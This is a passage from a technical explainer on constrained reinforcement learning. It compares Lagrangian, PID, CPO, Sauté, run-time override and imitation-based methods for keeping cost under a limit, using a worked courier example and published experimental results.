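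2. The program subtracts $d$ from the average episode cost and moves λ by this excess, never letting it fall below zero.
3. Two networks called critics learn to predict future totals from each state, one for reward and one for cost.
4. The program uses the critics to estimate two advantages for each recorded action. The reward advantage $A_R$ is how much more reward the action led to than the policy usually gets from that state, and $A_C$ is the same comparison for cost.
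5. PPO trains the policy on the combined advantage $A_R-\lambda A_C$, making actions more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For example, a courier who divides deliveries evenly between the middle and safe routes has an average reward of 6 and an average cost of 0.5. The middle route's advantages are $7-6=1$ in reward and $1-0.5=0.5$ in cost, for a combined advantage of $1-0.5\lambda$. At a price of $\lambda=1.5$, the combined advantage is 0.25, so PPO makes the middle route more likely. At a price of 2, it is zero, so PPO leaves the even split unchanged. The fast route's combined advantage at that price is $4-3.5\times 2=-3$, so PPO makes it less likely.

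PPO limits each change through the objective

$$\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),\qquad A=A_R-\lambda A_C,$$

where $q$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps $q$ between the two bounds (0.8 and 1.2 are common settings). If the courier took the middle route half the time, the objective offers no further gain once that probability passes 0.6, so changing routes entirely takes several rounds.

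*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the standard form of the multiplier step. The excess is calculated from the undiscounted sum of costs per episode, while the cost critic usually estimates discounted totals, so the price and the policy respond to slightly different quantities. The price is updated with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the slope. The price therefore does not change in proportion to the excess, and it is no longer the exact running total it was in the courier example.

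### Why cost oscillates, and what a controller adds

The tabular courier switched routes at once, so the price never strayed far from 2. A learner that changes gradually produces larger swings. Suppose the courier takes the middle route with probability $p$ and the safe route otherwise. Then $J_R=5+2p$ and $J_C=p$, and the Lagrangian rises with $p$ at the rate $2-\lambda$. If the learner moves $p$ at this rate while the price accumulates the excess,

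$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2-\lambda,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\alpha\,(p-0.5).$$

Differentiating the equation for $p$ and substituting the one for λ gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}=-\alpha\,(p-0.5).$$

The same equation describes a weight on a spring without friction. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around 0.5 indefinitely with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The price rises while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost falls back to the limit. By then the price is too high, so cost keeps falling.

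Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this quarter-cycle lag from control engineering. A controller that responds only to accumulated error is called an integral controller, and it tends to overshoot. An example is a heater that responds only to how cold the room has been so far. In the paper's general equation, which follows an earlier analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, friction comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. The courier's functions are straight lines in $p$, so that example has no friction.

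Their repair adds two terms to the price. In the notation of later work, with $\xi_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the excess,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\big\}.$$

$I_k$ is the accumulated excess, kept at or above zero, and using it alone gives the ordinary update. The proportional term $K_P\,\xi_k$ raises the price as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as cost is back within it. $\Delta_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell, and lets the price rise before cost reaches the limit. In the courier's equation, the proportional term adds $-K_P\,dp/dt$, which is friction and makes the swings die out. The method is called PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot that had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Their plots show cost and the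 multiplier swinging throughout training with the ordinary update, and the swings shrinking with PID control.

Slow learning makes the lag worse. In the example with regions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran 400,000 short episodes with an algorithm that takes only small policy steps. Around episode 382,000, the multiplier passed the level at which the policy should have switched, but the policy didn't switch until around episode 390,000. In the meantime, both the multiplier and the temporary violation kept growing.

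PID control adds settings that need tuning. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate again, and that a large derivative gain makes it sensitive to noise in the episode costs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of all disturbances to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary update and PID control are both special cases of its formula.

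### Fixed and adjusted prices in experiments

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest comparison. In the expanded 2026 version, they trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at 25 fixed prices from about 0.1 to 10, with ten runs from different random starts for each price on each task. They plotted the resulting agents' reward against their cost to estimate each task's frontier. Including the runs with adjusted prices, the study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

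The curves have very different shapes. On the circle task, tightening the limit reduces reward only slightly until the limit reaches about 20, then sharply below that. On the button task, the slope is nearly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again. The true frontier is concave, so it cannot include the last steep stretch, and PPO probably failed to find the best policies there.

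The best fixed Lagrange multiplier also varied from task to task. A designer would have to run much of the sweep to find it, and by then would already know the frontier between reward and constraint cost, so the multiplier would add little.

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the price under a cost limit of 25: fixing it at the value where their smoothed cost curve crossed the limit, adjusting it with the ordinary gradient update, and adjusting it with PID control. On the four tasks with a speed limit, the average reward and cost over the last 5 per cent of training were as follows.

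| Robot | Fixed price: reward, cost | Gradient update: reward, cost | PID control: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862, 4.8 | 2,746, 22.3 | 2,965, 16.8 |
| Ant | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |

With the fixed price, every robot used less than half of the allowed cost. Spoor and colleagues attribute such gaps between the cost and the limit to the smoothing of their curves. A jump like the courier's, where a tiny change in price moves the cost from one corner of the frontier to another, could produce the same pattern. Among the methods that met the limit on average, the gradient update earned the most reward on two robots and PID control on the other two.

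The costs also vary widely around their averages. Under PID control, HalfCheetah's mean cost is 16.8, with a standard deviation of 28.3. Costs cannot be negative, so with a spread that large, some measurements must exceed the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they care about, since the Lagrangian update only approaches the limit over time.

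The comparison shows that PID control is not a safe default, but it does not settle how good PID control can be, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with the derivative term switched off. In the first version of the study, which used four navigation tasks, the gradient update matched the best fixed price on two tasks and beat it on the other two. This is more surprising, because in theory the optimal fixed price should achieve the same value. Spoor and colleagues' explanation is that a changing price leads the agent through different policies during training, so it can end up at a better one.

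Other experiments also found drawbacks to fixed penalties. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared a learned multiplier with fixed ones between 0.1 and 0.5. The larger fixed values were close to the learned ones but still led to more violations. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, looking for the largest that preserved at least 75 per cent of the reward earned without a penalty. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, even 0.3 preserved less than that. An adjusted multiplier in the same work peaked at between a quarter and a half of its allowed maximum, mostly within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined. A penalty fixed at that peak would have been too high for the rest of the run.

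Lagrangian methods avoid having to choose a fixed penalty, but they require a step size for updating the multiplier, which can also be chosen badly. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that different step sizes noticeably changed the learning curves of these methods. The effect was strongest in a method that learns a separate multiplier for each state.

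### A price for each state

A single Lagrange multiplier penalizes constraint cost at the same rate in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes a policy too cautious in safe places and leaves it unsafe near hazards. They also require the agent to avoid violations at every step from every possible starting state, which is stricter than limiting average cost. Each state $x$ then needs its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$, and because a robot has infinitely many states, a neural network has to compute the multipliers.

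A network that sets a price for each state oscillates more than a single price does. Raising the price at a hazard also raises it at safe positions nearby, because the network gives similar states similar prices. Once the policy has learned to avoid the hazard, the training data no longer contain it, and the network can lose the high price it learned there. A suitably sized update to the network's parameters can also change the prices by too much or too little.

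Zhang and colleagues make two changes. First, they calculate the price that each state should have and train the network to reproduce it, as in ordinary supervised learning. The target is

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho\,F(x)\},$$

where $F(x)$ is zero or less only if the policy stays safe from $x$ onwards, and $\rho$ is a positive weight. One choice for $F$ is the discounted count of future violations. That count is never negative, so under this rule the target price could rise but never fall. Other choices of $F$ are negative in safe states and let the price come down again.

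Second, they add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The courier with a single price shows why this helps. With a squared penalty, the courier maximises

$$5+2p-\lambda(p-0.5)-\frac{\rho}{2}(p-0.5)^2,$$

and the best probability is $p=0.5+(2-\lambda)/\rho$. At a price of 2 the only best choice is now $p=0.5$, where before every value of $p$ tied. The price also settles faster. With $\rho=2$ and a price of 1.5, the courier chooses $p=0.75$, which exceeds the limit by 0.25, and the update $1.5+2\times 0.25$ gives the correct price in one step. A neural policy approaches its best response only roughly, so real training is less tidy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and report more stable training with both higher reward and better safety than the methods they compared against.

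### Structural Dual Adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with the inspector's choice of price. The policy is held fixed, with an average cost of $c$, and the inspector chooses the price $\lambda$ between 0 and some maximum $\lambda_{\max}$ that minimizes the Lagrangian. Only the term $\lambda(d-c)$ depends on the price, and it is linear in $\lambda$, so the best price is 0 if $c$ is below the limit $d$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ if $c$ is above it. At $c=d$, all prices are equally good. With a limit of 0.5, the best price is 0 at a cost of 0.49 and $\lambda_{\max}$ at a cost of 0.51, even if the measurements are perfect.

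PPO-Lagrangian does not make this jump, because it moves the price a little at a time and never solves the inspector's problem exactly. The argument is therefore not an explanation of the oscillation seen in practice, which Yu and colleagues put down to the interaction between price and policy. What it shows is that solving for the price outright, with no step size to tune, requires a different objective. Theirs is

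$$g(\lambda)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\big]+\lambda(d-c)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of a single episode, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are positive settings. This function has one lowest point, which moves smoothly as the policy changes, and a simple search finds it after each batch of episodes. Between the two ends of the allowed range, the price satisfies

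$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-d\big).$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is a weighted average of the episodes' costs, with more weight on episodes in which $R-\lambda C$ is high. The policy is about to imitate these episodes, so a high $m(\lambda)$ is an early sign that cost will rise.

Suppose the courier takes the middle route on a quarter of the days and the safe route otherwise. The average cost is 0.25, below the limit of 0.5, so the exact response would set the price to zero. With $\tau=1$ and no price, the higher reward of the middle route raises its weight from 25 to about 71 per cent, so $m(0)$ is about 0.71. The sum $c+m(0)$ exceeds the limit, so the price is positive even though the average cost is still below the limit. With $\beta=4$, it is about 0.95.

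The value of $\beta$ determines where the process settles. At the courier's correct price of 2, both routes have the same penalised return, so $m=c=p$, and the equation becomes $2=\beta(2p-0.5)$. With $\beta=4$ this gives $p=0.5$, which exactly meets the limit. With $\beta=2$ the courier settles at $p=0.75$, which exceeds the limit, and with $\beta=8$ at $p=0.375$, which reduces the reward from 6 to 5.75. Yu and colleagues derive the general formula $\beta=\lambda^*/m(\lambda^*)$ for the right value, so a designer would need to know the optimal price to set $\beta$. In their bounds, a larger $\beta$ likewise tightens the guarantee on cost and loosens the one on reward. Convergence is guaranteed only if $\beta$ is small enough, and only for policies stored as tables with a bonus for randomness, not for neural networks.

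The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Yu and colleagues combined their rule with PPO and soft actor-critic and tested it on speed-limit tasks and on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. They report that rewards were competitive and costs stayed closer to the limit. On six of HASARD's 18 settings, the PPO version earned more reward than the human baseline while its average cost stayed within the limit.

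## Other ways to keep cost under a limit

A Lagrangian method penalizes cost and relies on the policy to adjust, so an agent can spend much of its training above the limit. Other methods build the limit into the policy update, the agent's state, a controller that can overrule the agent, or the choice of episodes that the agent learns from. These methods give up different amounts of reward. The courier example, with four routes and a cost limit of 2, is useful for comparing them because the highest reward within that limit is 8, achieved by mixing the middle and fast routes.

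### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) checks a policy update against the limit before making it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general method for neural policies that keeps cost near the limit throughout training.

The difficulty is that the program has recorded episodes from the current policy $\pi_k$ only, and would have to run any other policy to learn its true cost. CPO therefore estimates the cost of a new policy from the advantages $A_R$ and $A_C$, which compare each action with the current policy's usual results. Each update solves

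$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The last condition limits how far the policy may move. The KL divergence $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}$ measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones in a state, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is its average over the states that the current policy visits. The policies for which this average is at most $\delta$ form the trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, restates that the estimates are reliable close to $\pi_k$ because they have the same value and slope as the true returns at $\pi_k$.

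This problem is still too expensive to solve for a large network, so CPO simplifies it again. It replaces the reward and cost estimates with straight lines in the network's parameters $\theta$, with slopes $g$ and $b$, and the KL divergence with a quadratic function whose matrix is $H$:

$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)-d+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

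A program can solve this problem quickly by finding two multipliers, one for the cost limit and one for the trust region. CPO computes both from scratch at every update, whereas the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian accumulates the amounts by which cost exceeded the limit in the past. The program then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy both conditions.

Suppose the courier takes the fast route with probability $p$ and the middle route otherwise, so the cost is $1+3p$. With $\delta=0.01$, the trust region around $p=0.1$ allows a step of about 0.04. The first four updates take $p$ to 0.14, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.31. The fifth stops at 1/3, where the reward is 8 and the cost is exactly 2, so the cost does not overshoot the limit.

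If the courier starts at $p=0.5$, the cost is 2.5 and no policy inside the trust region meets the limit. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest:

$$\theta=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Two of these recovery steps bring $p$ down to 0.36, and from there an ordinary update can reach 1/3.

### Why CPO can still exceed the limit

In that example the cost is linear in $p$, so the estimate is exact. The estimate is wrong when one change in behaviour makes another more costly. Suppose the short cut that needs a turn at the bakery and another at the church crosses the square at a cost of 4. A courier who makes each turn with probability 0.1 has an average cost of $0.1\times0.1\times4=0.04$. If both probabilities rise to 0.3, CPO estimates the new cost as 0.20, because the estimate uses the old probability of reaching the church. The true cost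 is $0.3\times0.3\times4=0.36$.

The error is proportional to the product of the two changes, so small steps reduce it quickly. With $\delta=0.01$, both probabilities could rise only to about 0.145, and the estimate would be too low by about 0.008. Achiam and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any two policies,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

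$D_{TV}(s)$ is half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The trust region limits the average of $D_{TV}$ to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so after an exact CPO update

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

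With the common settings $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical, so CPO uses the trust region instead.

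Even this loose bound applies only to the exact problem. The program estimates the slopes and the current cost from a limited number of episodes, and when it shortens a step, it checks those same estimates rather than the true cost. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. A learned model predicted how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon, and the program added that probability to the cost.

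The CPO experiments used simulated robots that circled inside a boundary or collected apples among bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region often ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. Starting that method with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the cost down but substantially reduced reward. When a four-legged robot was trained on the circle task with a fixed penalty weight, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot earned no reward. Most of the published learning curves show the cost with the safety margin included. A separate comparison on the true cost found that CPO nearly met the limit without the margin, and that adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining error.

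Projection methods update the policy in two steps. The first improves reward regardless of cost, and the second moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. If the first step takes the courier from $p=0.31$ to 0.37, the second brings $p$ back to 1/3. The second step can also correct a policy that is already over the limit, which reduces the need for a separate recovery rule. An early algorithm by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya (2007) projected the direction of the update instead of the policy, and Achiam and colleagues object that it could not stop a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. A projection is also only as accurate as the cost estimate that defines the limit.

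CPO and projection methods seek the highest reward that keeps average cost within the limit, so in principle they give up no more reward than the limit requires. However, because they constrain only the average, individual episodes can still exceed the limit. For example, the courier at $p=1/3$ incurs a cost of 4 on about a third of its deliveries.

### A budget for every episode

Sauté RL (the name is short for "safety augmented") aims to keep every episode within the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, treat the limit as a budget and add what remains of it to the state. In their experiments, which did not discount cost, the budget $z$ follows

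$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t),$$

and the agent receives a different reward once it has overspent:

$$\tilde r(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}r(s_t,a_t)& z_t\ge 0\\ -n & z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

No constraint remains, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. On the fast route, the courier's budget of 2 falls to 1, then 0, then −1 after the third step in the square, and each step from there brings a penalty of $n$. If $n is large enough, the best choice is to take the middle route on every delivery, which gives a reward of 7 instead of the 8 that the average limit would allow.

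The agent needs to observe the budget because the right action depends on how much it has already used. Suppose a budget of 2 has to last for three deliveries. A courier who can see the budget takes the middle route twice and then the ring road, for a total reward of 19. A courier who cannot see it, and must never exceed it, has to take the ring road every time and gets 15. Sootla and colleagues found the same effect with an agent that had to balance a double pendulum. When they hid the budget, the agent left much of it unused and its task score fell.

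If the penalty is infinite and some policy still has a finite expected result, the best policy meets the limit with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, which weakens this guarantee. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit. When $n$ was raised to 10,000 or more, some episodes went over the limit again, probably because penalties that large destabilize training when ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1.

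In the study's Car Goal task, a car-like robot drives to a goal past a hazard in a fixed position. The table gives the mean and two quantiles of the cost per episode. A 90% quantile of 52 means that nine in ten episodes had a cost of 52 or less.

| Agent | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
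| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian on the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |

Sootla and colleagues label the task score a cost, but they describe the higher scores of CPO and the Lagrangian agent as better than Sauté's, so a higher score is better. Sauté's score is therefore 5 per cent worse than the unconstrained agent's, which is a small gap compared with a standard deviation of about 0.45. All the figures come from training data.

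Sauté's advantage in this comparison is smaller than it looks, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at the unconstrained agent's average cost, about 20. A limit on average cost at that level barely constrains CPO or the Lagrangian agents, so their high quantiles do not show that they failed to meet it. Sauté also had some bad episodes, despite its mean cost of 0.22. If at least 99 per cent of its episodes had zero cost, the rest must have averaged 22 or more, which is over the budget.

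Reacher, a task in which a robot arm has to avoid a region near its target, is a better test because the limit of 10 is well below the unconstrained agent's average cost of 18.15. CPO's average cost was 9.95, just under the limit, but its 90% quantile was 11.69, so more than a tenth of its episodes exceeded the limit. Sauté's average was 4.51 and its 99% quantile was 9.12. Sauté's task score was −61.35 and CPO's was −60.88.

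One Sauté policy can also serve many limits, since the limit is only the starting value of $z$. An agent trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60. However, Sauté does not prevent violations during training, because the agent has to exceed its budget before it can learn to avoid the penalty.

### Overruling the agent

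An override, also known as a shield or run-time assurance, checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it looks unsafe. For the courier, this could be a navigation device that has the square's location stored and locks the handlebars when the courier is about to turn into it. The courier then always takes the ring road, for a reward of 5, and leaves the allowed cost of 2 unused.

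Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared an override with a Lagrangian agent on three simulated machines that have to stay balanced: an upright pendulum, a pole on a cart (CartPole) and a hovering quadrotor, which is a drone with four rotors. The agent chooses a force and also how long to hold it. It earns more for longer holds, because fewer decisions save computation and communication. The override predicts the tilt $q$ at the end of a hold of length $\tau$ from the current tilt, its speed and its acceleration:

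$$\hat q=q+\tau\dot q+\tfrac12\tau^2\ddot q.$$

If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), a simple backup controller takes over for the shortest permitted hold. The Lagrangian agent used the same prediction but received only an adjustable penalty when the predicted tilt exceeded the threshold. Both agents learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action. A hard violation is a time step at which the actual tilt exceeds the threshold. The results below are averages over three training runs, each taken at its best point.

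| Machine | Hard violations, Lagrangian | Hard violations, override | Average hold, Lagrangian | Average hold, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 0% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
| CartPole | 0.00% | 0% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Quadrotor | 35.40% | 0% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian agent's violations had risen to 43 per cent of time steps on the pendulum and 59 per cent on the quadrotor. Its violation rate of zero on CartPole is weak evidence that the agent is safe. A CartPole episode ends as soon as the pole passes the threshold, so few time steps can be in violation however the agent behaves.

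The override also improved task performance. Removing it shortened the average hold by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Haroon and colleagues explain that an agent with a penalty has to stay well clear of the threshold, while an agent with an override can commit to long holds. The override replaced only 0.37 per cent of actions on the pendulum and 1.96 per cent on the quadrotor.

Haroon and colleagues say the override's zeros are true "by construction", which is weaker than a proof that the tilt stays within the threshold. They prove that, in a simplified linear model of each machine, a backup action never increases a combined measure of the machine's distance from balance, as long as the motors are strong enough to carry it out. They note that the tilt can still grow for a while as that measure falls.

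The designer must know in advance the equations of motion near the balance point, the strength of the motors, a safe threshold and a working backup controller. The prediction must also be accurate one step ahead. The method does not cover navigation or manipulation, so it would not work unchanged on the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

The results also depend on the learning algorithm. On a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, the theorem no longer held at the chosen control interval, and Haroon and colleagues replaced DQN with soft actor-critic. The Lagrangian agent then had no hard violations either, and its average hold of about 0.31 seconds was slightly longer than the override agent's 0.302 seconds. So the large gaps in the table reflect how badly a soft penalty worked with DQN on those machines, and another learner may stay safe without the override.

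### Imitating the agent's own good episodes

The last method sorts complete episodes and needs no estimate of future cost. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) call an episode good if its reward is at or above a threshold $R_G$ and its cost is within the limit. An episode is bad if its reward is below a second threshold $R_B$ or its cost is over the limit. With a limit of 2, $R_G=6$ and $R_B=4$, the courier's middle route is good. The fast route is bad because its cost is too high, and the alley with steps is bad because its reward is too low. The ring road's reward falls between the thresholds, so that route is neither good nor bad.

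In its simplest form, the method deletes the bad episodes and clones the rest. If the deleted episodes all have below-average reward and a cost over the limit, the average reward cannot fall. Deleting every episode over the limit guarantees that the average cost of the rest is within the limit, but it can lower the average reward. For example, a courier who takes all four routes equally often averages a reward of 6.25, but only 5 without the fast route. This argument assumes that some policy can produce exactly the remaining episodes, which may be impossible when the environment is random.

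SIM, the algorithm that Hoang and colleagues tested, instead uses a discriminator $K(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the bad set rather than from a mixture of good episodes and the agent's current behaviour. The agent receives a reward of $\ln\frac{1-K}{K}$, which is high where $K$ is low. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would draw the agent towards the bad set, so it is presumably a mistake.) As the agent practises, the program adds its new episodes to the good and bad sets. The courier ends up on the middle route, with a reward of 7. As with Sauté, the limit applies to each episode, so the fast route never counts as good.

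Hoang and colleagues set a cost limit of 18 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They first trained a starting policy by PPO-Lagrangian with a looser limit of 28, so that it would produce more high-reward episodes and more unsafe ones to learn from. SIM then earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two newer methods related to CPO. On the two box-pushing tasks, SIM's reward matched or exceeded that of an unconstrained PPO agent. Wherever SIM earned more, the PPO agent must have been below the frontier.

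Versions of SIM that learned from only the good or only the bad episodes did worse than full SIM on the two tasks where Hoang and colleagues tested them. Plain behavioural cloning of the good episodes earned high rewards but exceeded the cost limit, even though every episode it copied was within the limit.

SIM needs less information about cost than CPO or Sauté, because it can sort episodes using only a yes-or-no label for each one. But it can only imitate good episodes that the agent produces. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will not work if a strict limit makes such episodes hard to generate.

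| Method | Mechanism | Assurance about cost | Knowledge required | Courier's reward at a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and projection | restricts each policy update | average cost stays near the limit during training; the formal bound is loose | cost of every step | 8 |
| Sauté RL | adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises overspending | every episode within the limit in theory, rare breaches in practice | cost of every step | 7 |
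| Run-time override | replaces actions with a predicted violation | no violations if the predictions and the backup controller are reliable | a model of the machine, a safe threshold and a backup controller | 5 |
| SIM | imitates good episodes and avoids bad ones | feasible on average in the idealised version; met the limit in tests | total reward of each episode and whether it broke the limit | 7 |

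## When the allowed cost is zero

A demonstrator who completes a task without incurring any cost suggests a stricter limit than those considered so far, $d=0$. This limit is the easiest to state, but it removes the slack that Lagrangian methods normally use to adjust their multiplier.

### Zero on average means zero almost always

Because costs are never negative, no episode can offset the cost of another. The earlier bound on the share of episodes with a cost of $k$ or more, $J_C/k$, is now zero for every positive $k$. A feasible policy therefore incurs no cost in any episode, except perhaps in events with probability zero. Limits on average, per-episode and per-step cost now allow the same policies, so the town no longer has to choose between them. Cost during training still has to be considered separately. Discounting no longer affects which policies are feasible, since a discounted sum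 of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost is zero.

In terms of the occupancy measure, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=0$ requires $\rho_\pi(s,a)=0$ for every pair with a positive cost, so the limit becomes a list of forbidden state-action pairs. The list must also include pairs that have zero cost but make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Once a designer removes all the forbidden actions, an ordinary problem without a limit remains. That problem has a deterministic best policy, so the courier takes the ring road every day instead of flipping a coin to choose a route.

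The list can also remove too much. If a gust of wind can push the courier into the square from any street, no policy has a cost of exactly zero, and the constrained problem has no solution. If the demonstrator has no recorded cost, that is some evidence that a solution exists.

### A price that can only rise

With $d=0$, the multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,J_C(\pi_k).$$

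Since $J_C$ is never negative, the Lagrange multiplier never falls. Suppose the courier again starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 0.1, and chooses the safer route in a tie.

| Delivery | Price before the delivery | Route | Cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | fast | 4 | +0.4 |
| 4 to 11 | 1.2 rising to 1.9 | middle | 1 | +0.1 |
| 12 onwards | 2.0 | safe | 0 | none |

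A courier who preferred the middle route in a tie would ride it once more, and the price would stop at 2.1. Here the courier settles on the right route, whereas under the limit of 0.5 the courier alternated between two routes indefinitely. The first eleven deliveries cost 20 in total, which is the final price divided by the step size. With a step size of 1, a single fast delivery would raise the price to 4, and the courier would take the ring road from then on. That price is twice as high as necessary, but this does no harm if the courier knows the value of every route exactly.

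A learner that keeps exploring has more trouble, because the price keeps rising. Suppose the courier tries the fast route on 5 per cent of deliveries, whatever the price. The average cost then never drops below 0.2, so the price rises by at least 0.02 per delivery and passes 200 within 10,000 deliveries. Suppose also that riding the ring road clockwise earns 5 and anticlockwise earns 4. At a price of 200, an exploratory ride scores $10-800=-790$. If the courier compares 20 deliveries in each direction, one extra exploratory ride in one direction's sample lowers that direction's average by about 40, which hides the difference of 1. The courier stays safe except when exploring, but it can learn hardly anything more about reward.

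This loss is explicit in some algorithms. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) divides the policy's training objective by $1+\lambda$ to limit its size, so when $\lambda$ is 200, the reward has a weight of about 0.5%. A designer can cap $\lambda$, but while it stays at the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty weight.

A multiplier that never falls can still be useful. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the oscillation under positive limits to the multiplier falling once the policy is within the limit, so they add a second multiplier. For each sampled state where the cost critic predicts too much cost, their program tries small random changes to the action to find one with a lower predicted excess. The size of this correction is never negative, and the constraint requires it to be zero, so the second multiplier can only rise or stay the same. It does less damage than the multiplier in the courier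 example because it has no effect in states where the program finds no correction.

### What the missing slack takes away

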